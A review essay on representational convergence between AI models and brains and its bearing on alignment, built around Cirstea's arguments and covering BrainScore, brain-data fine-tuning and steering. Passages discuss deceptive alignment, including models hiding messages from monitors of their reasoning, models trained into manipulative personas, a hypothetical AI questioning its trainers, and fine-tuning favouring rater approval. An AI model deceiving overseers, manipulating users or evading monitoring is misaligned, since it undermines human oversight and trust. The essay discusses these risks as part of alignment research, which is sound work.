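Much of the recent debate concerns the Platonic representation hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024), which holds that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues found two flaws in the evidence. Wider networks get higher similarity scores by chance, and deeper networks have more layers from which researchers can pick the best match. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the items to see what scores chance would produce.

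After this correction, most of the trend towards overall similarity disappeared. Networks still matched in which items were each other's nearest neighbours, but *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that they did not match in the distances between them. However, *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that the correction can remove the overall trend because of how it treats the best match over layers. Overall convergence therefore remains an open question. Matching neighbours may be enough for some of Cirstea's purposes, since people often explain a concept by giving similar examples.

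*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) adds that claims of convergence mean little until researchers specify which differences they are ignoring. If a study ignores any difference that a linear map can remove, and has fewer items than features, almost any two sets of representations will match. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from convergence, because models may also converge on the same spurious correlations.

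*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, found that untrained models were more alike (a similarity score of 0.864) than trained ones (0.612). The trained models were more alike in how they processed their input than in the later steps that led to an answer. The flaws that Gröger and colleagues describe may affect the exact scores, but the results suggest that models are similar partly because they share a design. A shared design is less convincing as an explanation of their similarity to brains, which have a very different design.

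### From what people value to values

"Good" may not be a natural abstraction, even if "tree" and "person" are. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth gave a 70 per cent chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict would represent human values in some simple form, such as a direction in their activations, but only about a 10 per cent chance that AI would end up aligned in this way without special effort.

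Wentworth later complained that almost everyone had missed the distinction between human values and their inputs. Wentworth is fairly confident that the inputs are natural abstractions, because people care about things like trees, cars and other people, not random collections of atoms. Wentworth is much less sure about the values themselves, which vary more between cultures than the concept of a tree does. One commenter pointed out that a model can learn what people call "human values" from text whether or not the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, but that this everyday concept is full of contradictions. The values that people would hold after ideal reflection might be a better target, but the commenter could not recognise those even from ten examples.

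Most of the brain studies concern responses to ordinary stories and photographs, so they support at most the claim about inputs. In the June 2023 replies, Cirstea took the findings to show shared features, "some/many of which are probably relevant for alignment", rather than a limit on what an AI could value. Cirstea also allowed that a model's representations could be a superset of human ones. Such a model would have the human concept of harm along with concepts that no person has. People could still refer to the concepts they shared with it, but they might not understand everything it used in its reasoning.

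### A fall in BrainScore as a warning

In November 2024, Cirstea proposed treating a sharp fall in BrainScore as a warning that a model's representations were becoming non-human. Such a warning would be useful if models drifted away from human concepts as they became more capable, because researchers could notice the change without first working out what the new concepts were.

But the warning could fail if a model adds new concepts while keeping the human ones. The regression behind a BrainScore can ignore any feature that doesn't help predict brain activity, so the model could score as well as before, even with a thousand new concepts. Chen and Bonner's result makes this a practical concern, because if fewer than ten dimensions account for most of a network's similarity to the brain, much of the rest could change with little effect on the score. Decoding would reveal more of the new concepts,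 but some human concepts would also look non-human because fMRI is too coarse to pick them up.

The test material matters too. A model might use a non-human concept when it designs a protein but not when it reads a podcast transcript, and researchers usually record brain activity while people hear or read material like the transcript. A BrainScore based on listening or reading may also miss differences in reasoning, if models can reason differently while processing their input alike.

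False alarms are also likely, because the number of features in a model can affect its score regardless of what they represent. A fall in the score would therefore be a reason to investigate, but a steady score would offer little reassurance. Researchers could test the proposal by training a model to use artificial concepts and checking whether its BrainScore fell.

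## Whether human-like concepts make models easier to align

Cirstea's strongest claim about alignment, made on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that outer alignment will probably come by default with language models. Cirstea was replying to a post that doubted whether anyone could make an AI system's goals refer reliably to something like "the American people". Cirstea strongly disagreed, because comparisons between models and brains, along with the models' own performance, suggested that models were probably already learning such concepts from language.

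If models have human-like concepts, people could specify a goal largely by naming it. Cirstea expected more trouble with robustness. A model given examples of a task in its prompt may pick up an accidental pattern in them instead of the task, and Cirstea cites five papers on such shortcuts. Cirstea suggests that a simple instruction like "be helpful" might be a more robust target, and that a longer prompt should make it easier for the model to identify the task. But shared concepts solve only part of outer alignment, because even if a model understands both "helpful" and "harmless", someone still has to decide what it should do when the two conflict.

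### Understanding human values and acting on them

A well-specified goal is of little use if the model doesn't pursue it. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares (2023) made this point in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, a reply to an essay in which Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that human values are easy for an AI to learn. Soares wrote that nobody disputed that an AI would work out what people want, and that the hard part was getting it to care. By analogy, evolution selected people for having descendants, but people who understand this still use birth control.

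Soares also imagined an AI trained on a detailed record of the mathematician John von Neumann's thoughts until it reasoned just as he did. It might then conclude, as von Neumann might in its place, that it was not human and should examine its motives before helping the people who trained it. This example challenges Cirstea's argument because such an AI could have very human-like representations and still not want what people want.

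Pope replied in the comments that the essay had made a stronger claim than Soares thought. Pope and Belrose meant that training can easily connect human values to a model's decisions, so an AI would become aligned before it became capable of destroying civilisation. Pope also rejected the comparison with evolution, arguing that it works very differently from neural network training. The disagreement is about what training does with the concepts a model already has.

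In June 2023, Cirstea had drawn much the same distinction as Soares, writing that AIs could represent human values "without being motivated to pursue them". Cirstea still expected the overlap to help in practice, because further training may favour features that a model already represents well. For example, people might reward a model for honest answers when, in every training example, the honest answer is also the one they already believe. The rewards would then fit both "be honest" and "tell people what they believe". If the model represents honesty more clearly than it represents what people believe, training may be more likely to settle on honesty.

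### An argument from three premises

In the discussion of Soares's post, one participant said a good theoretical argument could persuade them that a way of making AIs would produce an AI that cared about its user. Cirstea outlined such an argument with three premises, and another commenter replied to each premise.

Cirstea started from the premise that researchers will find good evidence that models represent human-like concepts and values relevant to alignment. Cirstea cited work by Antonello and colleagues on model size and a paper on the linguistic space that speakers and listeners share. The other commenter did not consider these much evidence. They wanted to see that a model represents a particular concept really well and that this concept matters for alignment. They would also be interested in a fit close enough to reconstruct the brain's representation from the model's, or the reverse,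 without losing any function. Cirstea then conceded that the papers were mostly examples of how to measure similarity and were "not that relevant to alignment", which leaves the premise with little direct evidence. Cirstea thought that studies of emotion understanding came somewhat closer, and mentioned the AI Safety Camp project on moral reasoning.

The argument also needs deceptive alignment to be unlikely, or the concepts it requires to be less accessible to the model. Cirstea listed several possible reasons to believe this:

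- Tests might show that models know too little about their own situation to deceive their developers.
- Training might favour solutions that need less computation, which would count against the extra reasoning that deception takes.
- A model might be unable to plan a deception without writing out its reasoning, which people could then monitor if it did not hide messages in the text.
- Researchers might erase the concepts that deception requires, or make them less accessible.

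The commenter agreed that this premise "would for sure do it", but did not think it reduced the problem much. That seems right, because showing that a capable model is not deceiving anyone is a large part of the original problem. Some evidence also counts against the idea that the relevant concepts are hard to access. Cirstea has since shared the abstract of *“Dark Triad” Model Organisms of Misalignment*, which reports that training on as few as 36 items from psychological questionnaires gave leading models narcissistic, psychopathic or manipulative personas. Cirstea thinks this is compatible with models acquiring human-like versions of these traits by learning to imitate human text. If so, a model with human-like concepts also has easy access to human ways of deceiving people.

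The remaining premise is that fine-tuning, the further training of a model for a particular purpose, favours strategies that use more accessible concepts. The commenter hardly doubted this and suggested it might be true by definition. It would be if "accessible" meant "likely to influence the fine-tuned model", but researchers can measure accessibility before fine-tuning.

### What fine-tuning favours

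In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), Cruz, Pona and colleagues, including Cirstea, tested whether reinforcement learning makes models rely more on extractable features. These are properties of the input that a trained model already represents in an easily used form. Lovering and colleagues had found this effect after fine-tuning on labelled examples. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts a model towards outputs that earn higher reward.

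They used GPT-2, a small language model, and had it continue the opening words of film reviews. A separate model scored how positive the resulting text was. For a prompt x, a continuation y and a score M(x + y), the reward before rescaling was

R(x, y) = M(x + y) if the target feature was present in x, and −M(x + y) if it was absent

The researchers added the target feature to some of the prompts, along with a spurious feature that tended to occur with it. In one task the target was a high rating out of ten, and the spurious feature was the word "review" next to the rating. If the two always occurred together, GPT-2 could earn the full reward by attending to either.

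To measure extractability, the researchers trained a classifier to detect each feature and calculated the minimum description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the classifier and the correct labels. This number is low if the classifier learns quickly. In the rating task, it was 207 for the target feature and 117 for the spurious one, so the target's relative extractability was 117/207, or about 0.57. A value below 1 means the target was harder to extract than the spurious feature.

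Cruz and colleagues then tested the fine-tuned models on prompts with only one of the two features. When no training example had separated the features, models earned more reward on these tests if the target feature was relatively easy to extract. The researchers also added training prompts with only the spurious feature. The table gives the share of these prompts that a model needed to earn high reward on tests with only that feature.

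| Target feature | Spurious feature | Relative extractability of target | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces | Hyphen at the start | 0.19 | 50% |
| High rating | The word "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" rather than "movie" | "A" at the start | 0.65 | 1% |
| Hyphen at the start | Even number of spaces | 5.64 | None |

Of the 24,576 training prompts, 1 per cent is about 246 and 50 per cent is 12,288, so a hard-to-extract target needed far more counterexamples. Even then, models often failed on prompts that contained only the target, a kind of prompt they had never seen in training. In the hardest task, with many counterexamples, GPT-2 may simply have learned to write negative text after every prompt.

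Cruz and colleagues warn against generalising too quickly, because they tested one pair of features at a time and left out runs in which fine-tuning had failed. The features were also much simpler than honesty or harm. A larger problem for Cirstea's argument is that this bias favours whatever is easiest to extract, whether or not it is a human value. If a model represents "what the rater will approve of" more clearly than "what is good for the user", the bias works against alignment. Developers could add examples in which the two differ, as the researchers did, but only if they can tell the two apart.

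### Training models on brain recordings of moral judgement

The AI Safety Camp project tried to make human-like moral features more accessible to a model. According to *Inducing human-like biases in moral reasoning LMs*, success might have led later training to favour solutions that use those features. It would also have been early evidence that people can use brain data to supervise how a model reaches its judgements, not only the judgements themselves.

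Karpov and colleagues used fMRI recordings by Koster-Hale and colleagues (2013) of people who read about moral violations and neutral actions and then rated each action on a four-point moral scale. They added one output layer to each model to answer questions from the common-sense part of ETHICS, a benchmark of moral questions, and another to predict activity in the 1,024 brain regions. They did 450 fine-tuning runs, which took 292 hours in total. The table covers the 120 runs in their main comparison. It shows average accuracy on the ordinary ETHICS test, where guessing would give 50 per cent, with the number of runs in brackets.

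| Model | Parameters | ETHICS and fMRI | ETHICS only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 108 million | 57.0% (35) | 58.3% (7) |
| BERT-large | 333 million | 62.0% (28) | 59.2% (16) |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 80.6% (4) | 79.0% (18) |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 864 million | 52.9% (9) | 64.1% (3) |

The brain data brought no consistent improvement. The averages are also unreliable, because runs of the same model varied widely. For RoBERTa-large trained on ETHICS alone, the 95 per cent interval ran from 49.7 to 91.6 per cent, so some runs had learned almost nothing. The team's February 2024 write-up, which counted a different set of RoBERTa runs, reported that those with brain data did about 7 points worse. In the November paper, they did 1.6 points better. An experiment this noisy could easily miss a benefit of a few points.

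Nor did fine-tuning significantly raise the BrainScores:

| Fine-tuning | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | DeBERTa-v2-xlarge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.217 | 0.173 | 0.271 |
| ETHICS only | – | 0.145 | 0.266 |
| ETHICS and fMRI together | 0.213 | 0.156 | 0.273 |
| ETHICS, then fMRI | – | 0.144 | 0.264 |
| fMRI, then ETHICS | – | – | 0.237 |

The largest increase was 0.002, and the standard deviations were about 0.1. Karpov and colleagues used vision regions as a control, expecting no improvement there, but the models scored no better in the regions of interest than in the control regions. So even the models' initial similarity to brains may have little to do with moral reasoning.

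This result doesn't refute the idea that more human-like representations improve moral judgement, because the researchers did not manage to make the representations more human-like. The failure may be due to the small amount of data, the coarse fMRI signal or the way the team trained the models. The team had also hoped to show that brain recordings add something beyond the participants' moral ratings, but never ran experiments with the ratings. The project does show that a few hundred attempts with an existing dataset and models of this size were not enough. Even a clear success on ETHICS would have shown only that a model could better recognise what people consider wrong, not that it would avoid doing it.

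### Finding concepts in the brain and steering with them

Another approach, the subject of Cirstea's 2024 Foresight talk, is to use brain activity to locate a concept inside a model. For example, researchers who think a direction in a model's activations represents harm could check whether it predicts the brain activity of people reading about harm. In a discussion that year, Cirstea called such ideas "more of a secondary research agenda".

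That discussion was about the post *Neuroscience and Alignment* (2024), which argues that researchers should study human values in the brain because it is the only working example of a system that has them. One commenter objected that the brain's moral reasoning matches human values only because social life and biological limits, such as the size of the brain, constrain it. The same algorithms in a brain hundreds of times larger might produce different values. The post's author replied that most people would still not want to kill their families for something meaningless, and that working out what determines a person's values is a technical problem. The objection also matters for Cirstea's approach, because a concept that researchers validate on people may apply differently in a system with very different abilities.

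In *Brain-Grounded Axes for Reading and Steering LLM States* (December 2025), Andric tried to steer small language models with brain data. Using MEG recordings of 12 people listening to 60 stories, Andric fitted a regression that predicted patterns of synchronised brain activity from a few properties of each word. Andric then separated the predicted patterns into 20 axes, learned how the activations of the model TinyLlama mapped onto them, and added the direction for one axis to the activations while the model wrote.

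Steering worked best along an axis related to how common a word is. Moving along it shifted the frequency of the words in TinyLlama's text by 0.92 standard deviations, while a random direction had no effect on the model's position along the axis. A direction derived from text alone had a larger effect, at 1.67 standard deviations. But Andric had included word frequency in the regression, and the axis largely disappeared without it. The axis also correlated only weakly (0.11) with how pleasant a word is. The experiment shows that researchers can steer a model along a direction obtained partly from brain data, but this direction had little to do with values.

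Xiao, Du and Lin (2026), in *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning*, report a more useful effect, on deductive logic. They used fMRI recordings of ten people solving 70 logic problems and gave the same problems to ten models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each layer they studied, they fitted an encoding model, ŷ = Wx + b, to the layer's activations x. If S measures how similar Wx is to the recorded response y, then

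g = Wᵀ ∂S/∂(Wx)

is the direction in which a small change to x increases that similarity fastest. In six models that had made mistakes on both kinds of problem, they found changes based on such directions that corrected every wrong answer. Random signals in place of the brain data worked less well. An average of the successful directions also improved four of the six models on new problems, and fine-tuning based on the method raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points.

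This makes the failure with moral judgement look less final, since brain recordings can apparently carry information that helps a model. But Xiao and colleagues kept the directions that led to correct answers, which they could do because everyone agrees on the answers to logic problems. For a disputed moral question, researchers would first have to decide which answer was right. The logic problems, like the more than 200 language tasks in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, also measure competence, not what a model is trying to do. Cirstea has cited the study by Xiao and colleagues and asked whether brain data might let a model learn from fewer examples than it would need with behavioural data alone. If so, that would be a practical reason to collect more brain recordings of people making moral judgements.

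### Cirstea's estimate of the risk

Cirstea is optimistic about shared concepts but does not think that AI is safe. In a November 2024 comment on Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), Cirstea was slightly more optimistic about the technical problem but put the overall risk closer to 20 per cent than to 5 per cent because of governance. Better evidence about brains and models would therefore address only part of Cirstea's concern.

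In comments from about late 2025 and 2026, Cirstea is hopeful about the technical side but gives no new overall figure. Cirstea calls current AIs "surprisingly safe and aligned" and thinks Anthropic's Claude models are probably already more prosocial companions than the median person. Cirstea is also "pretty confident" that AI could speed up much of safety research at least tenfold while adding no more than 1 per cent a year to existential risk.

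In these comments, Cirstea would rather have developers align automated AI safety researchers of roughly human ability, which could then work on the safety of superintelligence. Cirstea expects this to be easier because the training data should already contain examples of such people for a model to imitate. In this version of the argument, human-like concepts would no longer have to guide a system far more capable than any person. The argument still depends on the automated researchers pursuing the goals of the people they imitate, an assumption Soares questions with the von Neumann example.

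Cirstea still worries about governance, and doubts that public concern about AI will soon produce effective policies. Cirstea also thinks the risk of the United States becoming an autocracy is high enough that EU citizens can probably do more good by promoting Europe's own advanced AI than by working on safety for American laboratories.
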